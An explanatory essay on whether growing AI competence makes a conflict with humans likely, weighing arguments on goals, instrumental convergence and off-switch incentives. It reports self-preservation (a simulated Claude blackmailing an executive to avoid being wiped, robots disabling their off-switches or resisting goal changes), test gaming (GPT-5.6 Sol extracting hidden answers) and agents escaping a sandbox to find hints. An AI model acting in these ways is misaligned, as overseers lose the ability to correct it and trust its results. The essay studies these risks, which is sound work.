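# Does Rising Machine Competence Make a Clash Between Humans and Machines Likely?

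## The claim, and the steps between competence and a clash

People have argued since the nineteenth century over whether increasingly capable machines will come into conflict with their makers. Today the argument is about artificial intelligence (AI). It usually moves from the observation that AI systems can do more each year to the worry that some of them will act against human interests and resist attempts to stop them. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Provine rejected that inference in a short essay for Edge, a website whose editor, John Brockman, asked a large group of scientists and writers one question a year.

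Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) gathers 186 answers to that year's question. Brockman's prompt cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had just warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The fear was much older. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society bans machinery because of what it might become. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial servants revolt and kill most of humanity. Isaac Asimov later gave his fictional robots three laws to control them.

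### What Provine claimed

Provine concludes that big advances in what machines can do, whether or not the machines count as intelligent, are no reason for "paranoia" about a coming conflict with them. He gives two reasons. First, he thinks humans would win, partly because qualities that people are not proud of (cunning, deception, revenge, suspicion, unpredictability) baffle less flexible opponents, and partly because teamwork pools many minds into a "human superorganism". Second, he saw no sign that people would have trouble controlling machines, even ones that misbehave. He thought robots with Machiavellian habits and an urge to reproduce were a long way off.

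Either of these claims could be false while the other is true. "Humans will prevail" is a forecast about how a contest would end, so it grants, at least for the sake of argument, that there could be one. It also assumes that machines will be less flexible than humans, since cunning only baffles a less flexible opponent. Provine doesn't defend that assumption for future machines, and elsewhere in the Edge essay he treats it as an open question whether anyone could program a machine to deceive or take revenge. The leash claim describes the evidence as of 2015. It may have been fair then, but it can't settle much about systems that nobody had built yet, and AI agents carried out several hacking incidents in 2026.

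The conclusion is harder to check against events, because it concerns an inference. Someone could think Provine wrong about the leash and still agree with him that competence, taken alone, is a poor reason to expect a fight. ("Paranoia" is also a conveniently strong word. Few people will defend paranoia about anything.)

### Some terms

Competence, or capability, is what a system can do if it tries. Propensity is how often it does something it is able to do. A locksmith can open most of the front doors on her street, but her propensity to burgle her neighbours is presumably close to zero.

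An agent is a system that takes sequences of actions towards a goal. A pocket calculator isn't an agent, but a program that can be told to book a holiday and then searches, compares and pays is one. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. For someone saving up to see Japan, the trip is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one.

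Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. People can be misaligned with each other too. A courier who is paid per parcel might throw parcels over the fence in the rain to deliver more of them, when the sender wanted them to arrive intact.

A clash means machines acting against people's interests and resisting correction. It would be a small clash if a program that runs a family's heating let the house go cold to save fuel and locked the owner out of the settings when she tried to change them. Accidents, misuse and peaceful displacement are different problems with different remedies, though all of them can do more damage than the locked thermostat. A boiler explosion is an accident, a burglar who reads the heating data to learn when the house is empty is misusing the system, and a heating engineer who loses his trade to the program has been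 peacefully displaced.

### Four links

Between a competent machine and a clash that people have reason to fear, four things have to hold:

1. The machine can do serious harm.
2. It has a goal that conflicts with people's.
3. It acts on that goal, rather than deferring to people or settling with them.
4. People fail to stop it.

Strictly speaking, a clash has begun once the third link holds, and the fourth determines how bad it gets. The software that controls a power station satisfies the first link and, as far as anyone knows, none of the others. A chess program satisfies a version of the second and third, since its goal is to beat its human opponent, but it can't hurt anyone.

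The probability of the whole chain is the product of the four links' probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier links hold. Separating them makes it easier to see what people disagree about. If, to use made-up numbers, links two, three and four each have a 10% chance and competence affects only the first link, the total can't exceed one in a thousand, however competent machines become. If growing competence also raises each of those three chances to 30%, the ceiling rises to 2.7%, twenty-seven times as high, and it keeps rising as the machines improve.

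The main dispute is whether competence strengthens only the first link or the other three as well. Both positions already appeared in the 2015 answers. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, compiled at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, presents them together in excerpts from 32 of the essays.

On the "first link only" side, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach described intelligence as a toolbox for reaching goals. He said the motives of artificial minds would, at least initially, be those of the organisations that use them, which is a claim about the second link. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar claim. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich addressed the fourth link. He thought it easy in practice to limit the resources a new system may use, because engineers do this every day when they test new devices.

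Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, disagreed about the second link. He expected most systems to meet their goals better by preventing people from switching them off and by acquiring money and computing power, so a conflict could arise even from a harmless final goal. Stuart Russell thought the danger came from combining values that don't match ours with increasingly capable decision-making. On his account, the mismatch may have been there all along and starts to matter as systems become more competent.

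Competence plausibly affects the third link too. A system does better to defer if it would lose any struggle, and has less reason to if it would win. But MIRI cites Alexander Wissner-Gross, who argued that destructive behaviour is unintelligent because it is hard to reverse and so narrows what the machine can do later. If he is right, smarter machines would be more cooperative, and competence would weaken the third link.

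Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several warnings from November 2026 that can be checked against the four links. One comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. She expects that AI systems produced by a loop of AI-driven AI research would be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". This prediction is about ability, so it covers the first link and much of the fourth, but the quoted words give no reason for a conflict. Cotra may well have reasons for the middle links, but a reader who goes straight from her sentence to expecting war makes the jump that Provine objected to. Mother Jones also notes that the people giving such warnings form a small circle, and that outsiders dispute many of their premises.

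### "Not enough" and "not competent"

Provine concludes that competence is not enough to produce a clash. A different argument, common in the same collection, is that machines were not competent and would not be soon. The two arguments are easy to confuse because the same people made both.

Pinker (2015) makes two arguments in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. The first, of the "not enough" kind, is that goals are extraneous to intelligence. The second is that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". His confidence in safeguards relies on the second argument. He says the worry that a system might trample human safety while pursuing some other goal assumes that AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions, whereas slow progress would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes.

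The roboticist Rodney Brooks relied almost wholly on the claim about competence. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) uses "competence" more narrowly than it is used here, to mean the broad understanding that we assume in a person who performs a task well. Chess programs beat every human player, yet they could not explain why one move was better than another, or teach anyone except by playing against them. A program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy without knowing how a baby is put together, so a collage of baby parts might fool it. Brooks compared going from such performances to fear of runaway AI with seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drive.

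Bostrom (2015) accepted the low estimate of the machines, but his worry did not depend on how good they were at the time. In *A Difficult Topic*, he said that machines were "very bad at thinking" outside narrow domains. He also said that nobody knew how far off superintelligence was, and that controlling it looked harder than people had supposed.

### How the competence argument has aged

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of AI competence, the time horizon. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty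 of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, managed tasks that take about 12 hours. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few tasks hard enough to set an upper limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

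METR has since built harder tests and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the main findings. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

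Figures from inside a company are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, and OpenAI says humans remain central to the work.

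Pinker's description of AI progress as "hype-defyingly slow" can now be checked against a direct estimate of pace at one leading developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Even at the low end of the interval, this isn't slow. Pinker's date for human-level AI is still ahead (15 to 25 years from 2015 is 2030 to 2040), but his description of the pace no longer holds, and neither does the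 assumption, which depended on it, that there would be plenty of time for safeguards.

Brooks's argument has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a version of it with 2026 data. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, and that real work is messier. By his reading of OpenAI's internal figures, the length of the real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. So the gap between performing and understanding remains, and it counts against forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

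It counts for less against the first link, because serious harm doesn't require the all-round understanding that Brooks had in mind. Skill at breaking into computers might be enough, and progress has been fastest on tasks like this, where a machine can check whether the attempt worked.

These figures measure what models can do, so they don't refute the claim that competence is not enough for a clash. A model with a 12-hour horizon could in principle have any goal, or defer to people every time. In practice, testers have to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, as METR (2026) found in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.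 METR attributes the cheating partly to the model's propensities and partly to its prompts.

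## The view that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

Provine's conclusion depends on the claim that a machine could become far more competent without coming to want anything that harms people. The usual argument for this claim comes from psychology and evolutionary biology. On this view, the wish to dominate is a trait of primates, and people who fear clever machines mistake it for a trait of intelligence. The argument concerns the second of the four links, and holds that competence doesn't by itself give a machine a goal that conflicts with people's.

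### Pinker's argument

Pinker starts from the computational theory of mind, which treats a mind's beliefs as stored information and its thinking as computation on that information. Motivation, on this theory, is a matter of feedback that steers the system towards a target. A system can have a lot of one and little of another. A thermostat has a crude form of motivation, since it compares the room's temperature with its setting and acts on the difference, but it does almost no thinking. Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which leaves open what the goal is.

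Pinker thinks people who expect a superintelligent robot to depose its masters are projecting a human "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. He traces history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in the brains of one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few technological prophets imagine AI developing along female lines, good at solving problems and with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilisation.

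He also doubts that anyone would have a reason to build the drives in. The inventors of the car didn't copy the horse, and a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic needs no urge to attract a mate or avoid rotten meat. When he considers whether an AI system might deliberately disable its safeguards, he asks why it would want to. I think most readers would agree that anyone who predicts such behaviour should explain where the wish came from, and that great intelligence alone doesn't explain it.

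Pinker's argument doesn't depend on machines being unable to want things. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* comes closer to that position. It criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for dismissing the question of whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win. It argues that much of the book's case makes sense only if machines become conscious and acquire intentions. Pinker can't easily borrow this objection, because his theory explains motivation as feedback and control and leaves first-person consciousness as a separate, unsolved puzzle. On that theory, a machine with no inner life could still have a goal in the sense that matters for a clash, just as Stockfish takes its opponent's queen whether or not it is conscious.

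### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence spread among animals, like horns or claws, because it helped them survive and reproduce. Natural selection also wired those goals into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals win social rank too, so people are used to seeing cleverness and ambition together. But in the authors' view, intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and that the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

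Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies or a leading matriarch. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate with receptive females. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance, though competing males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

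Female Asian elephants are enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate, if the essay describes them correctly, because a single clever animal without the drive is a counterexample. They are a better case than the essay makes of them. Males and females presumably have about the same intelligence, so intelligence can't explain why only the males fight for rank. The sexes differ in how much they stand to gain by winning.

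That explanation is less comforting than the one about testosterone, however. Machines have no hormones, but if dominance appears where it is useful, a machine might seek control if that were useful to it, perhaps only as a means to something else. The evidence is also thin. The essay gives no figures for any of these animals, and all of them are products of natural selection, so they can't show how a mind that didn't evolve that way would behave.

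Dominance is also too narrow a measure, because a machine with no interest in ruling anybody could still resist correction. That is enough for a clash if it is also acting against people's interests. The philosopher Maarten Boudry shares Pinker's view and quotes his remark that one advanced form of intelligence, women, evolved without the urge to conquer. But in a footnote to his essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry admits that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone rewrite their goals. The argument therefore needs, besides the comparison between the sexes, a separate reason to think that machines won't try to preserve themselves.

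### Pagel on self-interest

In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (Pagel, 2015), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. He points out that some viruses do terrible things to people despite having no intelligence, so harmfulness and intelligence can each exist without the other. He even expects the lack of self-interest to make machines unusually good partners. Driverless cars could travel nose to tail at high speed, telling each other what they were about to do, and none of them would exploit the others' goodwill.

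Pagel makes a large exception for machines that have to compete for resources such as electricity in order to survive, and that can alter their own behaviour. He thinks such machines might become self-interested and eventually as capable of repression as people are, though this would take time and people would have to set it in motion. He also grants that aspiration, though not a necessary part of intelligence, provides a useful platform on which intelligence can evolve. His reassurance therefore depends on how people build and use the machines.

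The argument also has a logical gap, which Zador and LeCun's version shares. Even if every survival drive anyone has observed came from natural selection, it doesn't follow that natural selection is the only possible source. The claim that AI systems "did not need to" evolve a survival instinct doesn't show that they can't acquire something that works like one in another way.

### What LeCun and Pinker say now

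LeCun repeated his argument at a conference in Gurugram, India, in February 2026. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports him saying that humans desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he said, adding that of course nobody would. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he said he expects AI systems to work like a staff of diligent research assistants. Even if they are better researchers than the people they serve, he said, "we will still be their boss".

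The argument depends heavily on the word "hardwire", which fits the kind of machine LeCun wants to build. That machine would have an internal model of how actions change the world. A person would specify a desired end state, and the machine would search for a sequence of actions that leads to it. Its goal would be explicit, though it could still be the wrong one. ThePrint reports that LeCun expects these systems to be more controllable than large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

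LLMs acquire their behaviour less directly. A model first learns to predict text. People then rate its answers, and further training adjusts its parameters to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. LeCun himself complains to Manyika that such training can't cover the long tail of possible prompts, and that a model that seemed smart may produce nonsense on prompts its developers didn't train for. If training can't secure sensible answers in unfamiliar cases, it is hard to see why it would secure benign aims there. The assurance that nobody will hardwire a wish to dominate therefore has little bearing on today's systems, which don't get their dispositions through hardwiring.

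In September 2026, Quillette published Pinker's most recent statement, an open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays the news site The Decoder's account of the letter. Pinker still holds that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. The criticism fits other scenarios better than this one, since the machine's only goal is paperclips and it would take control only as a means of making them.

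But Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He now takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. His admission about recklessness weakens his argument about motives, because if a machine's goals come from its builders, careless builders could give it unsafe goals.

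Pinker also argues in his letter that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that pessimists wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated upwards. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that AI models' abilities rise together. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores. He adds that the models with the best scores are also better at agency and at keeping track of their own situation.

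This evidence, including the common factor in test scores, concerns competence rather than motives, but it weakens the comparison with the car and the horse. An engineer who designs a car chooses its parts and can leave out a horse's hunger. Training a general model gives the developer many abilities together, including some that nobody specifically asked for, and dispositions might come with them.

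### The orthogonality thesis

The idea that goals are separate from intelligence is also a premise of the opposing case. Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of their case for doom. Boudry uses it to argue for the opposite conclusion. He says that two superintelligent beings could pursue radically different ends, and that an intelligence could have no overarching ends at all and simply understand things.

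The premise that goals are independent of intelligence can support opposite conclusions because it doesn't establish how likely a system is to have a goal that conflicts with people's. It implies only that the probability is the same for a dull system as for a brilliant one. Pinker thinks the probability is tiny, because builders choose the goals and have no reason to choose bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very large, because they don't expect developers to succeed in giving the machine the goals they intend.

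Even a constant *p* is worrying if it is large enough. Suppose 5% of systems have bad goals at every level of ability. That is a nuisance at most among chess programs, but a serious problem among systems that can break into a hospital's computers. Rising competence therefore increases the danger even if, as Pinker's side says, it strengthens only the first link.

Bostrom's thesis is weaker than independence in this sense. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination may be very rare. A particular training method could also produce good or bad goals more often as it produces more intelligence, without contradicting the thesis. The thesis does rule out any guarantee that intelligence will make a machine either tyrannical or kind. Anyone who accepts Pinker's premise therefore can't assume that a machine intelligent enough to outwit people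 would be too wise to hurt them.

The dispute then depends on where actual AI systems get their goals. Pinker says the goals come from the builders. Two other possible sources are competition between systems and the human writing that developers train them on.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Pinker complains that discussions of the AI threat are "unmoored from evolutionary biology" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023), but at least one version of the threat draws on that field. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among developers selects for selfish AI systems. In Boudry's retelling in Human Progress, the race to build AI is already putting these systems through natural selection, though no one intended it. If so, Zador and LeCun's main premise no longer holds.

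Natural selection needs variants that differ, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and traits that affect how many copies a variant leaves. It doesn't need genes or bodies. In a loose sense, selection already acts on AI models. Models differ from one another, and developers reuse the data, methods and sometimes the parameters of earlier ones. A model that sells well gets run on more machines, and competitors imitate it.

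For selection to favour selfishness, the traits that help a model spread would also have to include ones that harm people, such as a tendency to make itself hard to replace. Competition would have to be so severe that a developer who rejected a profitable but untrustworthy model would lose the market to one who kept it. If careful developers can survive, or if customers avoid untrustworthy models, selection could just as well favour trustworthy ones.

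Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich answer that the process looks much more like the domestication of animals. Human designers decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they select for cooperativeness, friendliness and obedience. Cattle breeders similarly avoid breeding from a bull that has gored a farmhand. This selection can keep machines safe only if people control which systems get copied, can recognise the trait they are selecting for, and can bear the loss of rejecting a system that lacks it.

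Human control over copying is currently the firmest of these conditions, since companies decide which models to train and release. Boudry describes two ways to lose it. People might give it up deliberately, as in the "Robotic Park" imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, a fenced-off factory in which millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce. Boudry calls such a project reckless and says that Pinker, too, accepts that unsupervised Darwinian competition would change the risk. AI systems might also escape human control by going feral, as domestic animals do, and then copy and recombine themselves. Anything that survived millions of rounds of such selection could be expected to resist being switched off, so Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI should probably be banned. This is close to Pagel's exception. Boudry, Pinker and Pagel all accept that selection could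 make machines dangerous, but they differ from Hendrycks over whether it is happening now.

Recognising the right trait is harder. Boudry himself remarks that selection for obedience has made ChatGPT and similar models obsequious. Presumably their developers wanted helpful models, but users and raters like flattery too. Breeders get the trait they reward, which may not be the one they wanted. Likewise, a company that discards every model that misbehaves in testing will end up with models that behave well in testing, but whether they behave well elsewhere depends on how closely the tests resemble ordinary use.

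Pinker's remark about reckless releases counts against Boudry and Friederich on whether developers can be selective, because developers in a hurry, like hurried breeders, keep what more patient ones would reject.

On balance, domestication still describes the present better than blind selection. Major models have gone through only a handful of generations, and people have chosen at every step. A single training run makes a vast number of small adjustments, but these raise the model's score on tasks or ratings, and training doesn't normally reward a model for staying in existence. Hendrycks's argument gets stronger if developers lose the ability to hold back a bad model, or if AI systems replace people in choosing which systems to copy.

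However, domestication also has a limit. Sheep still run from strange dogs, although no farmer bred them to, because they inherited that fear from their wild ancestors. AI systems have no wild ancestors, as Zador and LeCun point out, but language models have a comparable inheritance because developers train them on human writing.

### Motives learned from human writing

An LLM learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. The text includes letters, court records and novels in which people threaten, flatter, bargain and beg for their lives. A model that predicts this text well must be able to produce the same kinds of writing. Natural selection gave the writers a survival instinct, and a model trained on their writing could act as if it had one too, even though selection never acted on the model.

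Boudry discusses a well-known simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude played an agent that monitored email at a fictional company. The chief technology officer planned to wipe it at five o'clock and replace it with another agent. Claude found evidence in his inbox that he was having an affair, and threatened to send the details to all relevant parties unless he cancelled the wipe.

He doesn't find this alarming. Models are very good at continuing a story, he says, and every part of this story pointed to blackmail. It presented the shutdown as a kind of death, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about it as if a friend were facing execution, so he would have been surprised if the model had not tried desperately to survive. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who regards such behaviour as role-play that depends heavily on context. In Krier's view, a model in a story about a rogue AI writes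 what a rogue AI would write, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

This explanation weakens part of Boudry's case. If he is right, the model behaved as though it wanted to survive, even though it had not evolved and nobody had hardwired that wish. Boudry accepts much of this. Because people lie and manipulate, he expects models to pick up the same habits however hard developers try to remove them in later training. He thinks role-play that works exactly like deception is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. He attributes this to agents being unpredictable and often incoherent, not to a stable disposition.

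Whether Claude was role-playing or has a stable disposition affects predictions of how it will behave elsewhere. If it was only continuing a story, the blackmail should disappear when the experimenters remove the affair, the deadline and the grieving colleagues, a combination few real offices would have. If it has a steadier tendency to protect itself, it should also do so in more ordinary settings. One theatrical scenario isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. It does show that the model can behave this way, and one part of the scenario, emails about replacing software, does occur in real offices.

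In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions a more specific worry. Some people argue that models trained partly on science fiction may learn from its takeover plots what an AI is supposed to do. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, tells Mounk that the idea of AI wiping out humanity exists mainly because of science fiction and films. Kaplan and the people Mounk describes could both be right, since stories that gave the public an exaggerated fear could also give models a bad example. Even Asimov's obedient robots had a law requiring them to protect their own existence, and Boudry thinks developers should reject it. But Mounk raises the possibility that models learn from these plots only in passing and offers no experiment. A direct test would compare models that differ only in whether their training text included such stories.

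Some unwanted aims may have little to do with either evolution or fiction. Mounk describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents working on a set of test problems got out of the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They were looking for solutions and for hints on how to do well in the test. Like the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, this looks more like an attempt to score well than an attempt to gain power. Pinker's side seems right to that extent, since the agents needed no wish to dominate anyone in order to break out.

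## The view that capable machines would seek power whatever their goals

The main argument for expecting a clash is that staying switched on, keeping the same goal and gaining resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal, so even a harmless one could bring it into conflict with people. These are means to an end, as the open internet is for an agent that breaks out of its test environment to raise its score. People who make this argument can agree with Pinker that intelligence brings no wish to dominate.

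Omohundro set out this view in 2008 in "The Basic AI Drives". His opening example, which Clark quotes in *The Veto Variable* (2026), is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, Omohundro wrote, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of other people's safety. He argued that this behaviour follows from the pursuit of a goal, without anyone programming it in, and described the drives behind it as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". According to Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Omohundro's remedy was to begin with a "universal constitution" that lists individuals' essential rights and creates social mechanisms to protect them.

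Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. The thesis is that some things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers often group these together as power. Similarly, someone saving to visit Japan and someone saving to open a bakery have different goals, but both want money and both want to stay alive.

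Most of the recent criticism concerns the "therefore" in Bostrom's thesis.

### Fetching the coffee

The best-known example is Stuart Russell's. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person nearby might switch it off. It can't fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public online exchange from 2019 in which Russell used a stark version of the example. In that version, the robot has a button that switches off the person, and pressing it carries no penalty. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would interrupt the robot.

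The role of competence is easier to see if disabling the switch has a drawback for the robot. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and failing is worth 0. There is a 0.01 chance that someone will switch it off first, and disabling the switch reduces the value of the outcome by *c*. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables it, so it does better to disable the switch whenever *c* is below 0.01.

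A clumsy robot might have a one in ten chance of wrecking itself by tampering with its own wiring, so its *c* is 0.1 and it leaves the switch alone. A more skilled robot with the same goal can do the job in a second at almost no risk, so its *c* is 0.001 and it disables the switch, even though it is no more hostile to the person than the clumsy robot.

Designers can reverse this choice by making the robot lose more than 0.01 whenever it disables the switch. But a penalty that is large enough for one job may be too small for another:

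| Robot | Expects if it leaves the switch alone | Expects if it disables the switch | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy (*c* = 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.9 | Leave it |
| Skilled (*c* = 0.001) | 0.99 | 0.999 | Disable it |
| Skilled, with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.979 | Leave it |
| Skilled, with the same penalty and a goal worth 10 | 9.9 | 9.979 | Disable it |

In general, the robot tampers with the switch only if *c* plus the penalty is less than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the goal.

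The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the assumption that costs fall as intelligence rises. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is guessing at the agent's desires. The objection is fair when the cost is a dislike, since a robot might hate tampering with wiring however skilled it became. But in this example *c* consists of lost coffee. Any robot that wants coffee minds losing it, whatever else it wants, and a more skilled robot would lose less.

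### Would anyone leave out the safeguards?

The 2019 exchange began when LeCun posted the essay he had written with Zador. Zador granted that switching off the person would solve the coffee problem, but only in the way that X = 642 and Y = −638 solve X + Y = 4. He thought this solution unnatural and unlikely, partly because people would retaliate, and he suggested that a truly omnipotent robot could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. He seems right, since a robot behind a force field is resisting correction even if it never hurts anyone.

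LeCun said he understood the coffee argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people who can build superintelligent machines are foolish enough to give them objectives with no safeguards. He also pointed out that the robot's drive to survive ends once it delivers the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off.

This last point is correct for errands, because once the robot has delivered the coffee, switching it off can no longer interfere with its goal. It doesn't help with jobs that have no end. Another participant, Elliot Olds, had already given the example of an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would have a reason to stay on for as long as there was money to make. LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build open-ended objectives into a very powerful machine without safeguard terms. The penalty in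 the coffee example is a safeguard term.

He added that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. He is right about the coffee robot, to which a disabled switch is worth a hundredth of a cup. But the strength of the goal depends on the situation. A robot certain that someone is about to switch it off would give up almost a whole cup to prevent that.

Russell said that people build machines with the wrong objective "all the time", in reply to the claim that only a fool would do so. His example was social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion too. Russell said this supported his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

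They were both right about Facebook, which chose a bad objective and later replaced it. Facebook could replace it because a system that ranks posts cannot detect that engineers are about to change it, and could not stop them if it did. The episode is therefore good evidence that people choose bad objectives, but weaker evidence that they could correct one in a machine that understood what they were doing.

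LeCun relied heavily on people's ability to correct machines. He said it would be incompetent to build a machine without a way to add new terms to its objective when it behaved unexpectedly, and he expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. (He also thought people could physically attack a rogue machine or build another machine to stop it.) But a robot whose goal is to get coffee has much the same reason to avoid having that goal changed to getting tea as it has to avoid being switched off. Gallow finds that rational agents tend to preserve their desires, while Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

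A penalty also has to cover the right acts. The coffee robot could leave its switch intact and lock the kitchen door, or persuade the person that nothing was wrong. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that commercial pressure would push companies to sell AI before they had got it right. Clark argues that even a genuine concern for human welfare might not prevent such acts. A machine with that concern would have no reason to destroy people, but it could still make the few people in charge of it less likely to overrule it, perhaps without harming anyone. His argument covers only machines that treat their objective as settled, and he acknowledges that people disagree about how common these will be.

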